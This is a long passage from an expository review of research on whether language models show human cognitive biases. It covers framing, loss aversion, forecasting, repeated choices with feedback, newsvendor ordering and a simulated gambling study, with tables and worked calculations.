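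A model that recognizes a problem could also make human-like errors if it has learned how people usually answer. Jones and Steinhardt varied the probabilities in the disease problem given to GPT-3. When the gamble had less than an even chance of saving everyone, as in the original, GPT-3 chose it 11% of the time in the version about lives saved and 60% in the version about deaths. This 49-point gap is almost the same as the human one. When the chance was better than even, the rates were 84% and 94%, a gap of only 10 points. GPT-3 may have relied on its memory of the original, or the better odds may have made the gamble attractive in either wording. Researchers would have to give people the same variations to find out which.

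Bini and colleagues also adapted two experiments with material no model could have memorised. In one, the models saw a chart of 40 numbers and forecast the next ones. A computer had generated each series with the rule:

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a random shock, and ρ sets how much of each value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2, a value of 50 should be followed by 10 on average. People forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect unusual values to last longer than they do. The smaller models made the same error. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were roughly correct one step ahead but made the human error five steps ahead. Telling these models the form of the rule made their one-step forecasts worse, although it makes no difference to people's. The large models' rational beliefs therefore extended to new material but were fragile.

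In the other experiment, the models looked at stock charts and decided how much to invest. People invest more when the most eye-catching stretches of a chart show gains. The researchers report that the larger models were more human-like than the smaller ones, but on the main measure only Claude 3 Opus leaned in the human direction. GPT-4 was close to zero, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still leaned slightly the other way.

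### Two larger surveys

The 16 questions test each bias only once or a few times. Malberg and colleagues used a much larger collection of tests and found no clear relation between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability. Their mean absolute score of 0.36 is hard to interpret because it is below the random chooser's 0.54. But nearly all the signed averages were in the human direction, including 0.41 for the framing effect and 0.33 for loss aversion.

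Two biases were strongly reversed. People tend to keep things as they are and to hold on to investments that have lost money, but the models on average preferred change in both tests. The simplest form of the inheritance claim does not predict this.

The other survey is *Artificially Biased Intelligence* by Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans, from January 2026. It covers 11 biases in financial decisions. According to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?*, it tested 48 models with 25 pairs of prompts for each bias. One pair described a bond as having a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating in one prompt and a 10% chance of losing it in the other. In another pair, both prompts contained everything needed to value a stock, but only one included the irrelevant fact that the stock had traded at $50 a year earlier. Schmitt's *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (2026) reports that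 the models were more likely to recommend investments described positively, and that the old price influenced their valuations. Newer models were less prone to framing and anchoring but much more averse to losses.

That partly agrees with Bini and colleagues, since loss aversion, a matter of preference, grew. The fall in framing effects agrees less well, because the question with the $1,000 and $2,000 gifts is a kind of framing test, and three of the four large models failed it.

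Results for a single model can also conflict between studies. In Malberg and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01 for loss aversion, which is practically none. When Bini and colleagues offered it an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, it gave the loss-averse answer 88% of the time. Loss aversion in these studies is therefore a result on a particular test rather than a fixed trait of the model.

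### Why preferences might stay human

Training after pretraining may explain the split, though none of these experiments tests this directly. Pretraining may teach a model both the human mistake about hospitals and the human dislike of losses. Later training then rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and statistics, which would correct the mistake about hospitals because that question has a right answer. But someone can refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 without getting any fact wrong, so training for correctness might leave the dislike of losses in place.

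Bini and colleagues conjecture instead that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like because people reward answers that match their own. Base models should already show the human pattern if it is left over from pretraining, but not if human feedback creates it. The pretraining explanation also needs a reason why older models, which learned from human text too, had less human-like preferences. Larger models may pick up subtle patterns in the text more fully, but the experiment can't show where the human pattern comes from because it included no base models.

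Some evidence suggests that a model's choices can change separately from its beliefs. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng found that emotional cues made GPT's investment choices worse without changing its estimate of the probability that a stock was a good one. But those estimates, like people's, were too cautious when the evidence was strong.

Other results count against the interpretation. If training for correctness removes errors of belief, models should do well at forecasts that can be checked against data. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked to predict short-term stock returns expected trends to continue, although individual stocks tend to reverse their recent movements. The models' confidence intervals were also too narrow. A Princeton University summary of a talk on this work (2026) adds that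 the models extrapolated more strongly than people do when forecasting the whole market.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, should be less prone to bias, since much of their training rewards correct answers. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* tested eight models on 4,800 judgements of whether a statement was true. The reasoning models were less inclined than the others to believe whatever they were told, but still more inclined than people. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning versions of the same models on medical questions that had an answer key and contained a misleading cue. It found that reasoning did not protect the models against bias. None of these studies includes a reasoning model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still make such errors.

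Language models' preferences are not reliably human-like either. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) measured eight biases in four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that without special prompting their answers were systematically more rational than people's. In *Too Smart to be Human*, Garcia (2026) found that simulated investors' demand for a stock fell by 45% when there were signs it was going viral, whereas human investors tend to buy popular stocks.

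The evidence supports only the narrower claim that large models have tended to answer rationally when a question reduces to a short calculation of a familiar kind. Most of the ten belief questions are of this kind, but belief questions in general are not, and models do not always answer the others the way people do.

### Prompts meant to correct the biases

Instructions changed the models' default answers only slightly. When Bini and colleagues added one sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the share of rational answers across the 12 models rose by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the second increase was only weakly significant. Asking for the answers of a real-world retail investor lowered the share on preferences by 3.9 points. By comparison, more than half of the large models' answers to many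 preference questions were human-like.

The researchers also tried two longer prompts on three questions about risk, and neither improved on the single sentence. One set out a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility and produced no significant change. The other summarised Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human errors and told the model to avoid them. Compared with the single sentence alone, it lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by 20.

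Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information interfered. A description of loss aversion may also make loss-averse answers more probable, even when it comes with a warning. Bini and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit the experiment in which GPT-4o weighted losses more heavily after reading an abstract about people who did so. A useful control would be a summary of equal length about something unrelated to risk.

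Chen and colleagues concluded that errors in stock forecasts are also hard to correct by prompting. They tried prompts that asked for step-by-step thinking or a statistical model, and others that warned against known biases, including the tendency to extrapolate. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* reports more success with a method based on financial causal knowledge, which cut bias by 68% in the most biased of 23 models, the one with the most room to improve.

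### After a user's biased remark

A question often comes after other messages, and the person who wrote them may be biased. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether a biased message affects a model's later answers. They gave eight models from 2024 pairs of prompts for nine biases, taken from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Each model received the prompts with no earlier message, after a neutral remark from a user, and after a remark that expressed one of the nine biases. A remark expressing the planning fallacy, for instance, would underestimate how long a project will take.

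The table shows the average size of the bias score, ignoring its sign, for three of the models.

| Model | No remark | Neutral remark | Biased remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Scores were higher after a biased remark than after no remark in six of the eight models, but most of the increase came from adding a remark, whether or not it was biased. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neutral remark raised the score by 0.086, and making the remark biased lowered it by 0.035. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly stated bias triggers resistance learned in fine-tuning, though they did not test this.

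Because these scores ignore the sign, a rise from 0.350 to 0.436 could mean that the model became more erratic and no more biased.

The study's most useful evidence on inheritance comes from comparing biased remarks with one another, which avoids much of this difficulty. If models copied the reasoning in their prompts, a remark showing anchoring should increase anchoring more than a remark showing another bias. Overall, matching the remark to the tested bias made no difference in any of the eight models. The main exception was the planning fallacy, where matching remarks had an extra effect in at least seven models. The result suggests that exposure to a bias, at least within a prompt, is not enough to make a model adopt it.

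### Which of these biases are faults?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that some alleged biases in models are reasonable responses that researchers have judged by the wrong standard of rationality. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), he defends models in three cases and finds a real fault in a fourth. In a later version of the argument, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, he proposes that a response should count as a bias in a model only if it would be one in a person, so any defence that works for people also works for models.

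The first case is Wason's problem with the cards A, K, 4 and 7, where turning the 4 is a mistake if the aim is to find an exception to the rule about vowels and even numbers. Thorstad draws on work by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who propose that people are instead trying to learn whether vowels and even numbers are connected at all. Suppose one card in ten has a vowel and two in ten have an even number. Half of the even cards have a vowel behind them if the rule holds, but only one in ten does if there is no connection, so turning the 4 helps to separate the two possibilities. The 7 never has a vowel behind it if the rule holds, and has one only one time in ten if there is no connection, so turning it usually reveals little. When both features are rare, the A and the 4 are the most informative cards, and they are the ones people choose.

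The defence works only if the task is read that way, although the instructions describe a rule without exceptions. It also does not cover every error that models make. When Binz and Schulz changed the order of the cards, GPT-3 chose A and K. In the example above, the K would have an even number behind it 11% of the time if the rule held and 20% of the time if there were no connection. That makes it the least informative of the four cards, so the defence would not justify choosing it, whether the choice was made by a model or a person.

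Thorstad's second case is a model that extracts drug interactions from text and is accused of availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily. The third is anchoring in code generation, where a model's output shifts towards code already in the prompt. Both have reasonable explanations. Favouring the more common type of interaction when a sentence is unclear is a sensible use of base rates, and existing code is often good evidence of what a programmer wants next. To tell whether a particular model relies too heavily on base rates or existing code, a researcher would have to work out how much reliance the evidence justifies.

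The fourth case is framing. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, found that language models, like people, reversed their choice on the disease problem when "saved" became "die". Thorstad accepts that the effect is real and undesirable. It may still have a different cause in models. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) points out that a leading explanation of framing in people is aversion to losses, and a program that predicts text has nothing to lose. If that is right, models make the same error as people through some process that depends only on the words.

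## Repeated choices with feedback: similar averages, different learning

The disease problem and most of the other questions above state the odds. An agent placing bets or opening search results often isn't told the odds and can go only by how its earlier choices turned out. Psychologists call these "decisions from experience", and people make different errors in them than when they can read the odds.

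### Why people neglect rare events

People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read a description of a gamble, but too little when they learn about the same gamble by seeing its outcomes. Psychologists call this second tendency underweighting of rare events.

Small samples are one explanation. Suppose a gamble loses one time in ten, and a person judges it by five past rounds. The chance that none of the five was a loss is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the gamble looks safe more often than not.

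People might rely on small samples because they are looking for patterns. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) favour this explanation in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, drawing on Plonsky's earlier work on human choice. Someone who has just seen a win, a loss and two wins may try to recall what followed that sequence before. Only a few past rounds will fit, and most of them will not include the rare event. This habit is useful where outcomes follow patterns, but it misleads people in experiments where the rounds are independent.

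### The same choice, 100 times

Horowitz and Plonsky gave people and models four tasks, each a choice between options A and B repeated for 100 rounds. They did not tell either group the odds, but after each choice they showed its payoff and what the other option would have paid.

The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024. Each played in two formats. In one, the rounds formed an ongoing conversation. In the other, every new prompt also listed all past choices and payoffs. Each model did each task 40 times in each format. The 110 human participants did one task each, with at least 25 people per task, and more points gave them a better chance of a £0.50 bonus.

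| Task | Option A | Option B | People choosing B | Models choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 for certain | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 74% to 90% |
| 2 | 0 for certain | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 28% | 14% to 49% |
| 3 | 6 or 0, equal odds | 8 or 0, paying in the same rounds as A | 91% | 59% to 96% |
| 4 | 6 or 0, equal odds | 9 or 0, paying when A does not | 65% | 50% to 61% |

The expected value of the gamble in Task 1 is:

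0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1

Option A pays 0, so the gamble is slightly worse on average, yet people took it 71% of the time and the models took it even more often. In Task 2 the signs are reversed, so the gamble is worth +0.1 on average, but both people and models mostly avoided it. In both tasks they chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it does.

These choices are not all errors. In Task 1 the gamble comes out ahead whenever 100 rounds contain nine losses or fewer, which happens about 45% of the time, so a chooser who kept exact averages would often have preferred it. But chance alone is unlikely to explain rates as high as 71% to 90%.

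Tasks 3 and 4 test a different effect. Option B is better in both. In Task 3, B never pays less than A, and people learned to choose it quickly. In Task 4, B pays more on average but less than A in half the rounds, and people learned more slowly. The models also did better in Task 3 than in Task 4. Judged by averages alone, the models had reproduced two well-known findings about people.

### Copying the last winner

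Horowitz and Plonsky then compared each sequence of choices with simple rules. One rule picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. Averaged over the four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, and 67% of people's.

The figure for people overstates how closely they followed the rule. In Task 1, the rule picks the gamble in about 90% of rounds because the gamble usually wins. A person who took the gamble 71% of the time, regardless of the previous round, would match the rule in 67% of rounds (0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1), the same rate as people in Task 1. By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini with the full list would have matched the rule 82% of the time by chance, but it matched 98% of the time.

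Task 4 allows a cleaner comparison because each option wins half the time and chance agreement is always 50%. People matched the rule in 58% of rounds. In the conversation format, both models matched it in 100%. Almost every choice the models made followed from the round before, even though they chose B 50% to 51% of the time overall, as they would if they were indifferent or guessing at random.

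In Task 2, 92% of GPT-4o mini's choices in the conversation format fitted a second rule, which was to stay with an option after a positive payoff and otherwise switch. Option A always pays 0 in this task and option B, the gamble, usually pays −1, so a chooser following this rule switches nearly every round. This alternation is the main reason the model chose the gamble 49% of the time, so that average is not evidence that it weighed the rare gain better than people did.

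People and models also reacted differently after a rare event. Models responded strongly in the next round, avoiding the gamble after a loss of 10 and choosing it after a gain of 10. One round later the reaction had almost disappeared. People's reaction was weakest three rounds after the event and then grew again, as if they thought another rare event was becoming due. In earlier experiments this wave-like response peaked about 12 to 15 rounds after the event. Neither model showed a clear wave.

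Surprise also had an odd effect on people. In Task 1, people who had chosen the safe option and seen the gamble win took the gamble next time in 48% of cases. If they had seen it lose 10, they took it in 58%. The surprise seems to have prompted them to switch, even though the safe option had just saved them from a large loss. The models instead moved towards whichever option had just done better.

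*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) notes that matching choices do not establish a shared mechanism. In the tasks with rare events, reliance on small samples may explain the choices of both models and people, but the models usually relied on a single round, while people seem to have drawn on a longer stretch of experience.

This counts against the idea that the models learned to neglect rare events from records of people making repeated choices, because they should then have picked up the wave and the switching after surprises too. Such records are probably scarce in ordinary text, though, and a model could still have learned a simpler human idea, such as sticking with what works.

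Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that next-word prediction causes the recency effect. In a conversation, a remark from 15 sentences ago is usually less useful for predicting the next word than the latest remark, so a model trained on conversations may discount old information even when it matters. Under this explanation, the effect would not depend on bias in the people who wrote the training text, which is also true of McCoy and colleagues' explanation of errors in decoding ciphers. It is also consistent with the finding that a full list of past payoffs weakened the effect only in some tasks.

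### Models that hardly switch at all

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found nearly the opposite behaviour in a later experiment, reported in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on bandit tasks, in which the chooser repeatedly picks between options with unknown payoffs. The model played a space explorer who visited Planet X or Planet Y in search of gold, and it saw only what it found on the planet it chose. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds under each of eight conditions, which combined two sets of odds with four settings for the randomness of the output.

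In one version, both planets had gold 25% of the time, so no strategy could beat another. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each planet in 50% of rounds on average, close to the 49% and 51% that people averaged in another study. But DeepSeek's even average came from combining lopsided runs. Its share for each planet had a spread of 0.45 across runs, compared with 0.18 for people. The spread would be 0.5 if half the runs visited only X and the other half only Y.

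With randomness at its lowest, the model chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds in between 90% and 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses, or about twice in 100 rounds, and GPT-4.1 switched after 9%, whereas a chooser that copied the last winner would switch much more often.

In the other version, X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 found gold in about 73 and 74 rounds out of 100, close to the 75 that a perfect chooser would average. But the models nearly always tried X first, and a program that visited X every time without learning anything would also average 75. Giving Y the better odds would have made it easier to separate learning from persistence.

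Wang and colleagues explain the rigidity with a standard model of learning, in which the estimated value of the chosen option changes after each round:

new value = old value + A × (payoff − old value)

If the learning rate A is 1, only the latest payoff counts, while at rates near 0 new payoffs hardly change the estimate. When both planets paid equally, the fitted rates were between 0.09 and 0.22, so one bad round had little effect. A second parameter measures how consistently the chooser takes the option with the higher estimate. Its fitted value was almost always the maximum the researchers allowed, so its true size is unknown. The learning model also has no term for repeating the last choice. A habit of repetition could produce much of the same data without any slow learning, and Wang and colleagues list such a term as something to add.

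These results may conflict with Horowitz and Plonsky's because the models differed or because the prompts did. Horowitz and Plonsky's prompts ended with both payoffs, so the most recent line showed which option had won. The space prompts ended with the planet just visited, which often dominated the earlier history too. A program that continues a text in the most likely way might copy the winner in the first case and the repeated name in the second. This is a guess, but showing both payoffs in the planet task would be an easy way to test it. Whatever the reason for the conflict, all of these models were trained to predict text, so next-word prediction does not always lead to recency.

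Both experiments also limited the models to one-character answers, which left no room for written reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, varied the amount of reasoning and had human data from the same tasks. They assumed that a chooser's probability of picking option k is proportional to:

exp(β × [Qₖ + φSₖ + ρRₖ])

Qₖ is option k's estimated payoff, Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and Rₖ is 1 if the chooser picked k last time and 0 otherwise. A high φ means the chooser deliberately tries options it knows little about. A low β makes choices more random, and a high ρ makes repetition more likely.

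In the simpler task, 45 people and several models chose between two options with stable average payoffs, in games of ten rounds. When answering without reasoning, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 earned about as much as people, but they chose more randomly, explored deliberately less often and repeated choices less often. These models behaved more like people when asked to think aloud, as did o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash when given more reasoning. With high reasoning, o3-mini explored deliberately more than people did.

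The benefit was smaller in a second task, where 31 people and the models chose among four options for 300 rounds while the average payoffs drifted. More reasoning made the models' choices less random in most cases, but the models still did not explore uncertain options effectively. People lost less than any of the models by missing the best option.

### Ordering stock

Choosing a quantity reveals more than choosing between two options, because each quantity can be compared with a calculated optimum. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will want. Unsold units are worthless, and each unit short is a lost sale. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B for 15 rounds at a time, with ten repetitions. After each round, the model saw the actual demand and its profit.

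If p is the selling price and c is the cost of a unit, the best order q* satisfies:

P(demand ≤ q*) = (p − c) / p

An extra unit is worth ordering as long as the price times its chance of being sold exceeds its cost. In the experiment, the price was 12 francs and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. At a cost of 3 francs, the formula gives (12 − 3) / 12 = 0.75. Demand is at or below 225 three quarters of the time, so the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75.

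People order too little of the cheap product and too much of the expensive one. A common explanation is anchoring on average demand, here 150.5, and adjusting too little from there. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measure this with an anchoring factor α:

q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

Here q is the actual order and μ is average demand. The order is optimal when α is 0 and equals average demand when α is 1. A value above 1 means that the order is even farther from the optimum than average demand is. The table below applies the formula to the average orders in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The human orders come from a classic study by Schweitzer and Cachon.

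| | Order at cost 3 (best: 225) | α | Order at cost 9 (best: 75) | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 176.8 | 0.65 | 134.1 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 176.0 | 0.66 | 168.9 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4 | 182.4 | 0.57 | 175.3 | 1.33 |
| LLaMA-8B | 147.7 | 1.04 | 158.5 | 1.11 |

For the cheap product, GPT-4o's average order was within one unit of the human average. But when the cost rose, people cut their orders by about 43 units, while GPT-4o cut its orders by 7. Anchoring and adjusting too little should leave an order between 75 and 150, as it did for people, but all three models ordered more than average demand. The models seem to have made a different error by largely ignoring the cost.

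People and GPT-4o also differed in how they changed their orders from round to round. Schweitzer and Cachon's participants usually left their order alone, even after a large miss. After the largest misses, they moved their order towards the previous round's demand in 17% of cases if they had started with the expensive product and 38% if they had started with the cheap one. GPT-4o did so in 100% and 83% of cases, respectively. People and GPT-4o had almost the same average order for the cheap product, even though people mostly repeated their previous order and GPT-4o kept adjusting to the latest demand.

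Zhao and colleagues' results only partly agree. They ran 20 rounds of the same problem with five models and also found strong anchoring on average demand in most of them. GPT-4o had an α of about 1 and GPT-4.1 of about 0.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had no such bias. But they report that models chased recent demand less than people do. They measured chasing by correlating each order with the previous demand, whereas Liu and colleagues counted the direction of each change, a method that can find chasing where there is none. If orders vary randomly around a fixed level, an unusually high order will tend to exceed demand and be followed by a lower one, which counts as a move towards demand. This could explain part of the disagreement, though probably not a rate of 100% after the largest misses.

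Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture and not from missing knowledge, but GPT-4o's results suggest otherwise. In a version of the task that included the formula and set demand between 901 and 1,200, its average order was 1,126, and the best order was 1,125. Having the formula, or a reminder to use it, was apparently enough for GPT-4o to order almost optimally. GPT-4 also came close, at 1,112, while LLaMA-8B was still far off at 1,002 and made arithmetic errors. The architecture explanation is also hard to test because OpenAI has not published the designs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

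### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment or the newsvendor experiment on models released in 2026. The percentages above describe models that are now old or were small to begin with, and they may not hold for newer ones. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested how models bet on a human expert or an algorithm after seeing both track records. In a January 2026 rerun of a study from mid-2024, newer models picked the stronger performer more accurately.

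*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports the closest newer experiment on learning from outcomes. The experiment offered 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, described either by their odds or by a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. Their choices had a correlation of at least 0.86 with those of a perfect expected-value maximizer, compared with 0.14 for people. Replacing the odds with a list of payoffs changed the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 only a little, but it made the choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 much more like people's and less consistent with maximizing expected value.

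A reasoning model might therefore neglect rare events much less than GPT-4o mini did. But Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and their models read a finished history and chose once, instead of choosing repeatedly as their own earlier decisions accumulated in the prompt.

Newer models still have trouble with repeated choices. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5 settled too early on poor solutions in interactive search tasks. They did worse than simple methods for balancing exploring new options with using what they had already found, and extra attempts helped them little. Splitting the attempts among independent runs and periodically summarising the history each improved the results. Both changes reduce the influence of a long record of earlier choices, although the improvement may have other causes.

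*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tests the most current models in a study of stock ordering. Four copies of a model ran a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and a factory for 40 simulated days. On day 11 they received a warning of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the importer's port. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a closure, so a simple expected-value rule adds 6 units to its target stock at 50% and 8.4 at 70%.

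When the update raised the chance to 70%, a chain following this rule ordered 14 extra units in total between days 11 and 15. The GPT-6.1 Terra chain ordered 12.5 extra units, GPT-6.2 Sol 25.7, Claude Sonnet 5.5 33.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 46.8. When the chance fell to 30%, the rule cut that day's orders to 1.9 units below normal, but Sonnet's chain ordered 5.4 units more than normal. The warnings raised costs for the Opus and Sonnet chains in all ten demand sequences tested. The increases for the two GPT chains were smaller and not statistically significant.

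All four models ran with low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more. Joo and colleagues' human benchmark was a formula fitted to players of an earlier ordering game, in which nobody received a warning. The over-reaction is therefore relative to a calculated standard, and we don't know whether people would over-react in the same way.

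## Betting and investing after losses

In most of the repeated tasks above, the chooser lost points in a bad round, but this did not limit what it could do next. In gambling and investing, a loss leaves less money for the next round, and the chooser also decides how much to risk and when to stop. Some gamblers chase losses, raising their bets or playing on to win back what they have lost. Loss chasing is closely related to the sunk cost bias.

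### A slot machine that loses on average

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. All six are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. Each game started with $100. The machine paid three times the bet with a probability of 30% and otherwise paid nothing, so the expected result for each dollar bet is:

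0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1

A player lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet, so not betting at all had the highest expected value. The game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money.

Every bet was $10 in half of the games, while in the other half the model chose a bet from $5 to $100 each round. The researchers ran both versions with 32 prompts, one for each combination of five optional additions. These were an instruction to set a target amount, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint at hidden patterns, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games for each pairing of betting version and prompt, or 3,200 games in total.

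"Addiction" here means only behaviour that resembles the clinical signs of problem gambling, and Lee and colleagues do not suggest that models feel cravings. Their three main measures all use the share of the balance that the player bets. The invented game below shows how they work.

| Round | Balance | Bet | Share of balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 0.10 | Loss |
| 2 | $90 | $18 | 0.20 | Loss |
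| 3 | $72 | $36 | 0.50 | Loss |

The player then stops with $36. Betting aggression is the average share, which is 0.27 in this game. Extreme betting is the proportion of rounds in which the player bets at least half the balance, here one in three. Loss chasing is the average of the following quantity over all losses after which the player bets again:

max(0, (next share − share) / share)

The share doubled after the first loss, which gives 1.0, and rose from 0.20 to 0.50 after the second, which gives 1.5. The loss chasing score is therefore 1.25.

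This score can be positive even if the player never raises a bet. Someone who loses $30 out of $100 and bets another $30 has gone from betting 30% of the balance to betting 43%, a relative increase of 0.43. A player who varied the bet at random would also score above zero, because reductions count as zero instead of cancelling out the increases. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the effect of a shrinking balance and treat the score as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss.

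### Fixed and free bets

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
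| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

The low bankruptcy rates for fixed bets are weak evidence of self-control, because a player with $100 who bets $10 a round needs at least ten rounds to go bankrupt, and the models stopped after 1.8 to 9.0 rounds on average. When players can choose the amount, a single $100 bet has a 70% chance of bankrupting them. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies with freely chosen bets (320 of 769) came from one large opening bet, before there was any loss to chase.

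After one loss, the share of their balance that the models bet rose by an average of 58% when they chose the bet size and 10% when it was fixed. The 10% rise comes entirely from the smaller balance, and some of the 58% probably does too. After one win, the share rose by 28% when the models chose the bet size. The balance is larger after a win, so they must have placed bigger bets, and some of the escalation therefore had nothing to do with recovering losses.

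### The same maximum bet

Lee and colleagues ran further games to separate the effect of choosing the bet from the effect of its size. Both versions had the same maximum bet of $10, $30, $50 or $70. Every bet in the fixed version was the maximum, while the model could bet any amount up to it in the free version. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with all five additions in the prompt, and ran 50 games per combination.

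At every maximum bet, the average bankruptcy rate across the three models was between 7.3 and 45.3 percentage points higher when the models could choose how much to bet. With a $70 maximum, the rate rose from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini.

Some of this gap arises because models avoided the large fixed bets. GPT-4o mini bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 bet, and it never played on after a first loss. Gemini is a better test because it played all 50 games in both versions. With free bets, it risked less per round (an average of $48, compared with $65) but played twice as many rounds and bet more in total. Even when the researchers counted only bankruptcies that occurred by the time Gemini had bet a total of $100, the rate was 26% with free bets and 12% with fixed bets.

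The effect also depended on the prompt. Without any of the five additions, the two GPT models never went bankrupt in either version at any maximum. With the same prompt, Gemini went bankrupt more often with fixed bets when the maximum was $10 or $50, but more often with free bets when it was $30 or $70. In the $70 games where it placed a bet, Gemini went bankrupt 34% of the time with free bets and 10% with fixed bets.

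### Choosing again after a loss

A model that bets freely can choose its own bet, choose again after seeing the result, and choose from a wider range. Lee and colleagues separated the effects of these freedoms in Llama-3.1-8B by adding them one at a time.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | $67.8 | 18% | 1.0 |
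| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.6 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.9 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.1 | 100% | 15.1 |

Almost all of the increase came when the model could choose again each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting is harmful because it allows loss chasing.

The table supports a slightly different conclusion, that the harm came mainly from continuing to play. The model's average bet was smallest under the rules that led to the most bankruptcies, and anyone who keeps making bets that lose money on average will almost certainly run out. Continuing was also unattractive under the first rule, because a player who lost the first $70 had $30 left and the program would bet all of it in the next round. Under the third rule, the player could continue with a small bet. The ability to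 bet less may have kept the model playing as much as any urge to bet more.

Small bets cannot be the full explanation, though. In the original experiment, when every bet was $10, Llama bet again after 94% of first losses, nearly the same rate as when it could choose the amount, but it then stopped much sooner. Being able to change the bet seems to have prolonged the game. Letting the model lower its bet but never raise it would show whether chasing losses is necessary for the longer play.

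### Self-set targets

The second experiment was an investment game without a casino setting. In each round the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles, which paid 1.8 times the stake with a 50% chance, 3.6 times with a 25% chance or 9 times with a 10% chance. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so choosing the third over the first increases the risk without changing the expected loss. Of the four prompts, one was plain, one told the model to set a target, one told it to maximise its reward, and one did both.

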